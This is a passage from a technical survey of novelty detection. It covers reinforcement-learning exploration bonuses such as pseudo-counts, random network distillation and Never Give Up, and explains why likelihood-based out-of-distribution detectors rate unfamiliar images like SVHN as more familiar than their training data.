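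The pseudo-count partly addresses the objection by Barto and colleagues that low probability is a poor sign of novelty. If the model's probabilities are simple frequencies, an event that happened once has a pseudo-count of 1, whether it happened a thousand steps ago or a million. The bonus that Bellemare and colleagues used, 0.05/√(N + 0.01), is 0.5 for a count of zero and about 0.05 for a count of one, so the first visit, however long ago, lowers the bonus much more than later visits do.

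The method depends on how the model learns. If training on a frame lowers the frame's probability, the pseudo-count is negative, and if the probability stays the same, the pseudo-count is infinite. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which tested stronger neural models in the same role, adds that the theory requires the model to learn more slowly over time. Density models can also give unfamiliar images a higher probability than the images they trained on.

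Bellemare and colleagues tested their pseudo-counts in Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a busy road. The agent waited for 250,000 frames, walked upwards for 250,000, and then repeated both phases. The pseudo-count for reaching the top of the screen was almost zero at the first crossing and grew roughly in line with the true number of crossings. It also rose slightly while the chicken waited at the bottom, because the two situations share parts of the picture. By the end, the chicken had been at its starting position about 140,000 times and at the top 1,285 times. The pseudo-counts put these in the right order, but they were only a fraction of the true counts, and their ratio was wrong. The order matters most for an exploration bonus, but a designer could not use the pseudo-counts directly to flag states visited fewer than, say, five times.

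### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues' method, random network distillation (RND), keeps neither counts nor probabilities. It uses two neural networks that each turn a frame into a list of numbers. The target network has random weights that never change. The predictor starts with different weights, and trains on the frames the agent meets to reproduce the target's output. The novelty score of a frame x is the predictor's remaining error:

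i(x) = ‖ f̂(x) − f(x) ‖²,

where f is the target and f̂ the predictor.

The target's outputs are arbitrary numbers, which are useful because the predictor can't match them without training. Suppose the target returns 0.8 for a frame and the untrained predictor returns 0.2. The score is the squared difference, 0.36. After several visits, the predictor returns 0.75 and the score falls to 0.0025. For a similar frame that the agent has never seen, with an enemy in a slightly different place, the target might now return 0.78 and the predictor 0.74, giving a score of 0.0016.

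This is a form of memory, though the predictor stores no frames. Each visit slightly changes its weights, and the agent can consult this memory only by running both networks and measuring how far their outputs differ. The memory takes up the same space after a billion frames as after ten. However, the agent can't look up when it saw something or delete a single entry, and new training alters the weights that hold what it learned earlier.

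Burda and colleagues tested whether the error behaves like a count by training predictors on images of handwritten digits. The training sets were all the same size but had different proportions of zeros and one other digit. Predictors that had seen more examples of the other digit had lower error on new examples of it.

"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error. The predictor may have seen too few similar examples, the correct answer may be random, the predictor may lack the information or capacity to give it, or training may fail to find the best fit. Only the first cause is evidence of novelty. RND rules out randomness and missing capacity by design, because the target always gives the same answer to the same frame and the designer can choose a predictor capable of copying it. Imperfect training can still cause error.

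The opposite problem is a predictor that copies the target too well, even on frames it has never seen. Burda and colleagues took the digit test as evidence that ordinary training does not produce such a predictor. However, *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) lists serious drawbacks of the method: the signal fades as the predictor adapts, and the method depends on a suitable initialisation of the random network. The two positions are compatible because a short test on digits is little evidence about a predictor that has trained on a game for billions of frames.

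RND agents also show that a rarely visited state isn't always worth visiting. Once the agent had collected the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are rare in the agent's past because they are hard to reach and survive, so their novelty score stays high.

### Never Give Up and the memory of a single episode

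Exploration bonuses based on counts or RND scores run out as states become familiar. *Go-Explore* (2019) calls the resulting problem detachment. For example, an agent may use up the bonus near the entrances of two corridors, follow one corridor, and later have no bonus left to draw it back to the unexplored end of the other. Go-Explore keeps an archive of interestingly different states and ways to reach them. It returns to one of these states without exploring on the way, then explores from there.

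Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, use a second memory that starts empty in every episode. At each step the agent converts the frame x into an embedding f(x), a short list of numbers, and compares it with the embeddings it has stored since the episode began. The episodic score is

r_episodic = 1 / (√(Σ K(f(x), f_i)) + c),

where the sum runs over the k nearest stored embeddings f_i, and c = 0.001 prevents division by zero. The function K measures similarity:

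K = ε / (d²/d_m² + ε), with ε = 0.001.

Here d is the distance between the two embeddings and d_m² is a running average of the squared distance to the k-th nearest neighbour. K is 1 for identical embeddings and falls quickly as the distance grows, so the sum behaves like a count of earlier visits. This is the same 1/√N bonus, except that similar states count as partial visits.

The full bonus multiplies this by a lifelong term α, which the agent computes from its RND error:

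i = r_episodic × min(max(α, 1), 5).

α is 1 when the RND error is average, and rises by 1 for every standard deviation above the average. Because of the limits, the lifelong term can raise the bonus up to five times but never lower it.

In an invented example with three neighbours, the agent returns to a spot it has just left. One stored embedding matches exactly, so K = 1, and the other two lie at the average distance, so K is about 0.001 for each. The score is about 1. In a corridor that is new in this game, all three neighbours lie at the average distance, so the K values sum to about 0.003 and the score is about 18. If the agent has often walked down this corridor in earlier games, α is at most 1 and the bonus stays at 18. If the RND error is two standard deviations above average, α = 3 and the bonus is 54.

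A corridor that the agent has visited a thousand times is thus worth 18 points again in the next game. This is intended for exploration, because the corridor may lead somewhere unexplored. The episodic memory alone would be useless for detecting change, since the beginning of every game counts as new.

Distances are of little use unless the embedding keeps the relevant information. In a busy street, pedestrians and cars produce endless new images even while the agent stands still. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore train the embedding network on a separate task, predicting which action the agent took between two consecutive frames. Pedestrians and cars don't help with this prediction, so the network isn't trained to represent them. The embedding keeps roughly the part of the scene that the agent controls.

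Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, compare states by travelling time instead. They train a network on pairs of observations from the agent's own walks to estimate whether one lies within k steps of the other. The estimate is near 1 for close pairs and near 0 for distant ones. The network compares the current observation with every item in the episode's memory, and the 90th percentile of these estimates is the overall similarity C. They use the 90th percentile rather than the maximum because a single mistakenly high estimate could otherwise hide a new place. The bonus is α(β − C), where α and β are constants that the designer sets. The observation enters memory only if its bonus exceeds a threshold. If every observation were stored, each would be one step from the last and nothing would count as new.

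### What the scores show

Bellemare and colleagues' agent, which used pseudo-counts, learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms in Montezuma's Revenge within 50 million frames, and one run reached 6,600 points. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero. Two years later, the best RND agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally finished the level. Never Give Up then became the first agent to score in Pitfall! without human demonstrations, hand-crafted features or access to the game's internal state. The table gives mean scores. PPO and R2D2 are general-purpose learning algorithms, and "dynamics error" is a bonus for errors in predicting the next frame's features.

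| Agent | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall! | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 4,753 | 6,464 | 69,571 |
| PPO, no bonus | 2,497 | 0 | 105 |
| PPO with dynamics error | 400 | 0 | 33 |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | −3 | 8,666 |
| R2D2, no bonus | 2,300 | −3.5 | 32,500 |
| R2D2 with RND | 10,400 | −0.5 | 19,500 |
| Never Give Up | 10,400 | 8,400 | 100,000 |

These figures are dated, and they are poor evidence about which memory detects novelty best because the amount of training grew along with the scores, from 100 million frames for the pseudo-count agent to about 2 billion for most RND runs and 35 billion for Never Give Up. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm. The newer bonuses brought no significant improvement on Montezuma's Revenge or the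 other hard games. On easier games, they sometimes made the agent perform worse than one that explored only by taking occasional random actions.

The R2D2 rows allow a fairer comparison, because all three agents share a learner and a training budget. On Montezuma's Revenge, the whole gain comes from RND and none from the episodic memory. On Private Eye, RND alone lowered the score, while the full Never Give Up agent tripled it. On Pitfall!, a simpler version of Never Give Up without RND scored highest, with 15,200 points. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspect this is partly because the on-screen timer makes every frame slightly different, which keeps RND's error high even within one room. Across all 57 Atari games, Never Give Up's median score was lower than the original R2D2's.

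Savinov and colleagues tested a reference agent in three-dimensional mazes that received a bonus for each new map cell it entered, calculated from its true coordinates. In mazes with no task reward, this agent scored 796 for area covered, against 475 for the reachability method and 191 for plain PPO. ICM, a method that rewards errors in predicting the next observation's embedding, scored only 72. The gap between 475 and 796 suggests how much coverage an agent loses when it must judge from images whether it has been somewhere before.

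### The same scores in recent work

RND and episodic memories are still in use. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple case of a wider method, in which a fixed random function supplies the uncertainty and a learned value function predicts how much more uncertainty lies ahead. It replaces the single random target with a distribution of targets, and finds that both this choice and keeping the network able to learn matter for reliable exploration. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) keeps a target network but samples its output from a normal distribution, to correct inconsistencies in RND's bonus and make the bonus decline in a mathematically predictable way.

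*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses two episodic bonuses. NovelD pays when a step increases the lifelong RND error, but only on the first visit to a state in the episode. E3B calculates

b = φᵀ C⁻¹ φ,

where φ is the embedding of the current observation and C adds up the products φφᵀ of earlier embeddings in the episode, plus a constant λ on the diagonal. With λ = 1 and nine earlier observations of φ = (1, 0), the same observation earns 1/10, while φ = (0, 1) earns 1. The bonus is high for directions that the episode's embeddings have not yet covered. Both bonuses look only at the current observation, which is a weakness when a single image doesn't reveal the state. Two identical rooms, one entered with a key and one without, would look the same to them.

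Researchers now also apply these scores to language models. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) applies almost the same formula as E3B to a model's internal representations of its answers, and rewards an answer that differs from the others in a batch for the same prompt. Its reference point is the current batch, with no record of earlier answers. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) runs RND on a language model's internal features while the model trains on mathematics problems. Features from several middle layers gave a cleaner signal than the last layer alone. Alternating rounds of exploration and optimization beat the paper's baselines with the same amount of computing, but this result is more about how to schedule the bonus than about how well RND detects novelty.

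*Joint Agent Memory and Exploration Learning via Novelty Signals* (2026) rewards an agent exploring software for behaviour that hasn't appeared earlier in the session. Rules based on code coverage, a record of which parts of a program have run, can check this without a learned comparison. The check is exact, but it requires access that an agent playing from the screen doesn't have.

### The noisy television

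Savinov and colleagues describe an agent that is in a maze and has a remote control for a television. Each button press shows a random image. An agent rewarded for failed predictions has no reason to look for the exit, because it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this the noisy-television problem.

The noisy-TV problem can occur without a television. In Burda and colleagues' tests, the simulator sometimes repeated the agent's previous action at random. The agent with the dynamics-error bonus kept stepping back and forth between two rooms of Montezuma's Revenge because it could never predict whether its next step would take it across the boundary. This helps explain its score of 400. In Savinov and colleagues' mazes, ICM agents learned to fire their weapon until they ran out of ammunition, because each shot changed the image on the screen.

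RND solves only part of the problem. It predicts a fixed function of the current frame, so a random choice between two familiar rooms doesn't raise its error. The error also falls over time for a television with few channels. But if every image is new, the predictor has never trained on it and the error stays high. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested this in a maze whose wall segments changed colour at random at every step. Their RND agent learned not to walk into walls, which would have ended the episode, and otherwise moved back and forth between two positions. An agent with an untrained random embedding did the same. When the embedding was trained to predict actions, the agent searched each corridor to its end before turning back.

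Under the reachability test, an image that appears after one button press isn't new, whatever it shows, because it is one step from the previous image. The same reasoning applies to firing, and the reachability agents did not develop a habit of firing.

Count-based bonuses can also reward variety that carries no information about the world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves this for a small world with only four possible observations, each a label. The agent can inspect the world or keep a changing display active. The density model starts each label with a count of one, so its pseudo-count is exactly N + 1 and the bonus is 1/√(N + 1). If the episode lasts at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the total bonus skips the inspection. Roughly, this is because 64 sightings of a single label give a total bonus of 14.6, while 16 sightings of each of the four labels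 give 26.7.

Another group of methods is designed to separate what the agent could still learn from what is random. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) trains a network to estimate how random each transition is, and subtracts this estimate from the prediction error. In a simple grid world, one action filled about half of the next observation with random numbers. This noise made an agent using the plain prediction error visit far fewer states, but barely affected the agent using the corrected error.

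In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) reward an agent for improvements in its model of the world instead of for the model's errors. The agent updates this model at intervals. A second network estimates how large the error for the current situation would have been before the latest update, and the bonus is this estimate minus the actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a noisy screen, both values might be 2.0, so the bonus is zero. For a door whose behaviour the model has begun to learn, the estimate might be 2.0 and the actual error 1.2, so the bonus is 0.8. Agents with this bonus explored more of a noisy maze and scored higher in Atari games than agents with other bonuses. The proof that the bonus tracks the information gained assumes Gaussian noise that has the same spread everywhere and is independent from one step to the next. Hou and colleagues still describe robust exploration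 around noisy televisions as an open problem.

### Forgetting as a source of false novelty

A memory that loses its contents makes old states look new. The predictor in RND trains mostly on what the agent has seen recently, and these updates can undo what it learned earlier. *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution* (2019) notes that when the prediction error for an old state rises again, the agent may treat the state as novel and stop exploring effectively. *Never Forget* (2019) reports that after long training, a curiosity-driven agent in the shooting game ViZDoom also mistook scenes it had already seen for new ones.

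How much an agent forgets depends on how it moves through its world. An agent that returns to the starting point after every game refreshes its memory of the first few rooms. *Neuro-Inspired Fragmentation and Recall to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Curiosity* (2023) found that errors rose when the environment had no resets, and also when episodes gradually became longer. As an agent gets better at a game, it survives longer and sees more other places before it returns to the start, which can worsen its memory.

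An agent that uses pseudo-counts can forget past visits in the same way. Bellemare and colleagues consider a density model that moves every probability a fraction a of the way towards the latest observation. If a, the learning rate, stays fixed, the pseudo-count formula reduces to N = ρ(1 − a)/a, where ρ is the probability the model assigns to the state. With a = 0.01, a state that makes up a tenth of recent experience has a pseudo-count of 9.9, however many times the agent has visited it. If the agent then spends 500 steps elsewhere, ρ shrinks by a factor of about 150 and the pseudo-count falls to 0.07. When the agent returns, it receives a bonus more than ten times as high as before, although the state is not new. The theory therefore requires a learning rate that decreases.

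*Amplifying the Imitation Effect* proposes storing past frames' features with the target's outputs and mixing them into the predictor's later training, so that errors for old states stay low. This brings back a stored list of experiences, which RND's compact memory was supposed to make unnecessary. Freezing the predictor once training ends would also prevent further forgetting, but any place the agent discovered afterwards would always look new.

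### Embeddings that discard what mattered

An embedding that ignores passing cars may also ignore something important. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compares four ways of representing a frame in 54 environments where the agent's only reward was a bonus for prediction errors. Raw pixels keep everything, including details that obscure the useful signal, and agents using them did badly throughout. Features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, keep most of the content but may keep the noise too. Random features don't change during training but may lose information. Features trained to predict the agent's action may leave out anything the agent cannot immediately affect.

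In practice, the loss was often small. Agents with action-predicting features collected more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75 per cent of the Atari games, and agents with random features did so in 70 per cent. But in these games, the player's character is usually what matters. If an enemy across the room started to move differently, an embedding trained to predict the agent's actions might not encode the change, and distances calculated from that embedding would then miss it too.

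Delayed effects pose a similar problem. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledge that their embedding learns from two consecutive frames, whereas some actions take longer to show their effects. If a lever opens a gate ten steps later, this training does little to make the network represent the gate. Reachability avoids this problem because its network estimates distances over many steps and can use any visible detail that separates early from late observations. It could still miss a change that doesn't affect travel time between places.

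### A familiar state in which an action has a new effect

All these methods compare the current state with states the agent has visited. Suppose an agent has mastered a room in Montezuma's Revenge and the programmers then swap the effects of the left and right buttons. Every frame that follows can be one the agent has seen many times. Such a frame has a high pseudo-count, a low RND error and an ordinary score from the episodic memory. In open-world research this change is a clear novelty, similar to the swapped images in the experiment by Xu and colleagues, but a memory of visited states does not reveal it.

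Never Give Up includes a network that predicts the agent's action from two frames, but the bonus doesn't use these predictions. If the left and right controls were swapped, the network would start to predict "left" whenever the agent pressed "right". A designer who monitored these errors would notice the swap almost at once, but by checking predictions rather than searching memory.

Counting actions as well as states doesn't detect a new result of a familiar action. The agent has pressed "right" in this room a thousand times, so that pair has a high count whatever happens next. In a world with few states, the agent could count complete transitions, and this combination of room, button and result would have a count of zero. With images, it needs something that generalises over transitions as a density model does over frames. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement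 Learning* (2026) takes a step in this direction by replacing RND's random functions with random value functions. These depend on what follows an action, so the bonus can reflect the environment's transitions.

An agent rewarded for learning progress may at first avoid the changed room. Before the swap, its world model predicted the room well, so the expected error is low. At the first wrong prediction the actual error is high, which makes the bonus in Hou and colleagues' formula negative. The bonus would turn positive only once the model had begun to learn the new rule. A monitor could, however, use the negative bonus as an alarm.

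*Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out that a bonus that fades with visits leads an agent to check its knowledge only if the world doesn't change. Dyna-Q+, an older method that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, gives a bonus that grows with the time since the agent last visited a state, rather than trying to detect changes. The agent therefore keeps returning to old places and can discover that they have changed. The bonus is no help in a room the agent uses constantly, because the time since the last visit is always short, but the agent will encounter the new effect there anyway.

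## Why unfamiliar images can look more familiar than the training data

A designer could also use a density model's probabilities directly, without converting them into pseudo-counts. Christopher Bishop proposed this in 1994. His method trains a density model on normal data, then flags any input that gets a low likelihood, meaning a low probability or, for continuous values, a low probability density. This works only if unfamiliar inputs get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that for several standard image collections, unfamiliar images get higher likelihoods than familiar ones.

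### House numbers and photographs

Their best-known test uses two collections of 32 × 32-pixel colour images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. The researchers trained a model on CIFAR-10 alone, then compared the likelihoods it assigned to CIFAR-10 photographs not used in training and to SVHN images. They repeated the test with Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothes, and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits.

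Their main model, Glow, is a normalizing flow, an invertible neural network f that converts an image x into a list z of equally many numbers. Training adjusts f so that the lists for training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian. The log-likelihood of an image is then

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |∂f/∂x|.

Here p_z is the Gaussian density, and the last term, the volume term, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. Glow calculates both terms exactly, so approximation error cannot explain an odd result.

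The table gives average scores in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Training images | Unused images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a gap of 1.075 bits per dimension gives the average SVHN image a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than that of the average CIFAR-10 photograph not used in training. The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so the gap is not due to a few outliers. On these pairs, a detector that flags low-likelihood images as novel does worse than chance.

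The same thing happened with a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones, and with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a probabilistic version of the autoencoder. Glow models trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet, a large and varied photograph collection, also gave SVHN the higher likelihood. Averaging five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. A Glow model trained on SVHN, however, does not give CIFAR-10 photographs the higher likelihood.

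### Simple images and shared backgrounds

Images of a single flat colour scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, better than either collection. That suggests the model gives better scores to simpler images, whatever they show.

Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the volume term, which was what had raised SVHN's likelihood. They built a version of Glow in which this term is the same for every image, and SVHN still came out ahead. This version is simple enough to analyse. If both collections have the same mean image, and a second-order approximation around that mean is good enough, then SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeds CIFAR-10's by

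(1 / 2σ²) × (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel. The α values depend on the trained weights, and σ² is the variance of the Gaussian. Because the α values are squared, they can't make the result negative, so SVHN should get the higher likelihood whatever the model has learned. The researchers say SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. As a check, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both datasets. The derivation doesn't strictly cover the original Glow, but the ranking it implies for models trained on ImageNet matched the results.

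*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini et al., 2021) splits the average log-likelihood of any collection q under a model p into two parts:

average log p(x) = −KL(q ‖ p) − H(q).

The KL divergence measures how badly the model fits the collection, and H(q), the collection's entropy, measures its variety. A collection with little variety can therefore score well despite a poor fit. For example, if the model is a Gaussian with variance 1 and the data have variance 0.25 around the same mean, the poor fit lowers the average score by 0.32 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), but the lower entropy raises it by 0.69. These data therefore score 0.37 nats higher than data that match the model in one dimension, and more than 1,100 nats higher in 3,072 independent dimensions.

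A related explanation concerns background pixels. According to *The Signal in the Noise* (2026), several researchers have argued that the likelihood depends mainly on low-level features that collections share, and much less on what the image depicts. Suppose a picture of a shirt has 600 plain background pixels that take 0.1 bits each to encode and 184 shirt pixels that take 4 bits each, for a total of 796 bits. An unfamiliar digit has 700 background pixels and 84 stroke pixels. Even if each stroke pixel takes 6 bits because the model predicts strokes badly, the total is only 574 bits, so the model assigns the digit a higher likelihood than the shirt.

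In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested a Diffusion Transformer, a model that learns to remove noise from images, after training it on ImageNet. It often restored noisy photographs of textures accurately although it had never trained on them, as one would expect if it had learned general rules about neighbouring pixels, but this is only indirect evidence that it had. Its restoration error was useless for detecting the textures as unfamiliar, but worked fairly well for photographs of plants and animals from another collection, iNaturalist.

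### High density and typicality

There is also a purely geometric explanation, which doesn't require any fault in the model. In a standard Gaussian with 1,000 dimensions, the log-density of a point x is

log p(x) = −918.9 − ‖x‖² / 2,

where ‖x‖ is the distance from the centre. Each coordinate of a random sample adds 1 to the squared distance on average. The squared distance is thus about 1,000, and the distance about 31.6, give or take 0.7. The log-density there is about −1,419. At the centre it is −919, which is 500 nats higher, yet no sample ever falls near the centre.

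Samples are rare near the centre, despite the higher density, because there is so little volume there. A thin shell at distance r from the centre has a volume proportional to r⁹⁹⁹. At distance 15.8, the density is e³⁷⁵ times higher than at 31.6, but a shell of the same thickness has e⁶⁹² times less volume, so samples are e³¹⁷ times rarer.

An alarm for low density would treat the centre as the most normal point of all. A typicality test instead checks whether the log-density is close to its average, which equals minus the entropy H. For N observations, the test accepts them as normal if

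| H + (1/N) Σ log p(x_n) | ≤ ε,

where the designer chooses ε. With N = 1, an ordinary sample of the Gaussian usually misses the average by about 22 nats and the centre misses it by 500, so a sensible ε rejects the centre.

On this account, a flat grey image is like the centre of the Gaussian, and SVHN images lie partway towards it. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) start from the same mismatch between high density and typicality, and conclude that a failed likelihood test doesn't necessarily mean the model is bad.

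Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, disagree. They argue that a model of CIFAR-10 is wrong if it gives house numbers a high density. The true density of house numbers should be zero, because even infinitely many draws from the CIFAR-10 distribution would not be expected to produce one. They also prove that if two distributions overlap, no test can separate single samples without error.

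That proof shows only that the error is above zero, so the error could still be very small. For example, points clustered tightly around the centre of the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian overlap with it in the required sense, but a typicality test would catch almost all of them. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, also doubt that the two collections are completely separate, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to either one makes its density positive everywhere.

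Model error is still the more convincing explanation for SVHN, because a very small error is enough. Suppose a model assigns 99.9 per cent of its probability to CIFAR-10 photographs and the rest to house numbers. This lowers each photograph's log-likelihood by 0.0014 bits in total, too little for training to correct reliably. Nalisnick and colleagues report that a Glow model trained on SVHN scores 2.057 bits per dimension on unused SVHN images. If the first model distributes its 0.1 per cent over house numbers as well as the Glow model distributes all of its probability, it scores SVHN images at 2.060, a much higher likelihood than the photographs get at 3.464. The entropy explanation is consistent with this, because if the collections are separate and the model is perfect, the KL term for SVHN is infinite and the simplicity of its images can't compensate.

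### What the impossibility results assume

Le Lan and Dinh make a more general case against density, because its value depends on how the data are described. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 metre. Measured by side length, every square has a density of 1. Measured by area, a square with a side of 0.01 metres has a density of 50 and one with a side of 1 metre has a density of 0.5, so the larger square now looks a hundred times less normal than the smaller one. They argue that with unlimited data, a method should give the same result under any continuous, reversible change in how the data are described.

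They prove that density fails this requirement. If the data have positive density throughout a convex region, some relabelling can turn that density into any chosen continuous score that stays above a fixed positive minimum. In two or more dimensions, a relabelling can also swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Knowing that the data follow a standard Gaussian is therefore not enough to identify which points are abnormal. The results also apply to the one-sample typicality test.

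Their pixel example needs no deliberate tampering. Almost all the pixels are near black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. The white pixels fill a thousandth as much colour space as the black ones, so both have the same density. A perfect density model flags the grey pixels and passes the white ones, though a person would pick out the white ones.

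None of this proves that density must fail on the pixel values of ordinary photographs, or that relabelling caused the SVHN result. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that people rarely choose inputs to mislead a detector. The mathematics also doesn't apply directly to discrete data, because relabelling leaves discrete probabilities unchanged, although someone still has to decide which inputs count as the same.

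Zhang and colleagues prove a different limit, which applies to any score calculated from a single input, even a score based on perfect knowledge of the normal distribution. If different inputs can share a score, some other distribution produces the same pattern of scores as the normal one. For example, a fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6. Under that model, rolls of a loaded die that always lands on six have the same likelihoods as fair rolls, so a likelihood detector can do no better than guess. The theorem shows that such a distribution exists, but not that it would occur in practice. It doesn't establish how well a detector does against a specified alternative, so it doesn't explain the SVHN result either.

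*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extends learnability results for trained detectors that Zhen Fang and co-workers first published in 2022. It covers classification in which test inputs may belong to classes missing from training. The paper uses the "probably approximately correct" definition of learnability, which roughly requires that an algorithm with enough training data get close to the best achievable error, with high probability, for every distribution in a stated family. Fang, Li and Liu derive a condition that any learnable problem must satisfy and use it to prove that learning is impossible in several scenarios. Overlap between classes could cause trouble because, if a known class and an unknown one can produce the same image, no rule can handle both correctly.

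These theorems rule out a guarantee for a whole family of problems, though Fang and colleagues say that some of the conditions may not hold in practice. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) relaxes the standard from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires, roughly, one amount of data that suffices for every case in the family, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Several of the negative results then become positive, but a designer who doesn't know which case applies may still not know how much data is enough.

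### Likelihood ratios

The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), and p(x) is only the denominator. Likelihood-ratio methods therefore train or choose a second, "background" model and compare the two models' likelihoods. Features that both models predict equally well cancel out. Relabelling the inputs stretches both densities by the same factor, which also cancels, so Le Lan and Dinh's objection doesn't apply to the ratio. No test outperforms the ratio if the background model describes the unfamiliar data correctly.

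In practice, the background model is a guess. Le Lan and Dinh list several options, including the distribution of normal data blurred with noise, a broader distribution that contains it, and the distribution implied by a file-compression program. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) compared such corrections on a VAE trained on Fashion-MNIST. "Input complexity" corrects the likelihood for how simple the image is. The figures are AUCs.

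| Unfamiliar images | Plain likelihood | Likelihood ratio | Input complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.165 | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 0.630 | 0.967 | 0.629 |
| SVHN | 0.998 | 0.546 | 0.999 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 1.000 | 0.991 | 0.508 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.490 |

Both corrections fix the failure on MNIST, which supports the explanations based on simplicity and background. But each does much worse on a case that plain likelihood handled almost perfectly. The paper's own method scored at least 0.887 on all eight of its test collections, but it may not do as well on inputs unlike those in the eight.

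### Typicality tests and feature distances

A typicality test needs the entropy and log-densities of the true distribution, but a designer has only a fitted one. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) found on synthetic data that the typical sets of the true and fitted distributions often overlap little, even when the model could have matched the true distribution exactly. It proposes training several models and accepting only inputs that are typical for all of them.

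Li and colleagues object that typicality depends on which property one measures. At the centre of the Gaussian, the distance of 0 is highly untypical, but the average of the 1,000 coordinates is also 0, as expected. They also claim that a point at distance 31.6 has a highly untypical average. That claim is too broad, because most points at that distance also average close to 0. However, the point whose coordinates are all 1 supports their objection, because it lies at exactly the expected distance but its average is about 32 standard deviations from the expected value.

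Another approach measures distance in the features of a trained classifier, which should depend more on content than raw pixels do. The Mahalanobis score is the smallest distance from the input's features e(x) to the centre μ_c of any known class:

s(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance of the features, so a deviation counts for more in directions where normal data vary little. But a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. Li and colleagues trained one to 95 per cent accuracy on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features almost exactly overlapped those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

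Li and colleagues tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, keeping only the feature directions that best separated the unfamiliar images from the familiar ones. This raised the AUC by more than 0.1 on average. But choosing the directions required the unfamiliar images, and the best choice for one collection of them made detection worse on others. Even a linear classifier trained on features from both familiar and unfamiliar images made errors. Li and colleagues call these errors irreducible for any method that uses the features, though a non-linear classifier might reduce them.

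A classifier's confidence is also an unreliable guide to whether an image is familiar. Across 14 models and three collections of unfamiliar images, a confidence threshold that accepted 95 per cent of ImageNet images also accepted an average of 66.5 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Size and broader training help. On ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes missing from ImageNet's standard set, the threshold accepted 77 per cent of images for a ResNet-50 and 56 per cent for ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a much larger model trained on internet-scale data.

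Better density estimates don't solve the problem either. If normal data follow a Gaussian around 0 and unfamiliar data one around 2, both with variance 1, a model with the correct mean of 0 has an AUC of about 0.86. Li and colleagues point out that moving the model's mean towards minus infinity raises the AUC to 0.92, because larger values then always score as more unfamiliar. They also found that deliberately worsening a density model's fit to image features improved its detection of ImageNet-OOD.

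They conclude that the standard methods are designed to answer the wrong question and should be replaced rather than adjusted. That seems right when nobody can predict what the unfamiliar inputs will be like, but their results vary widely, which shows that a method can work well for one kind of change and be useless for another.

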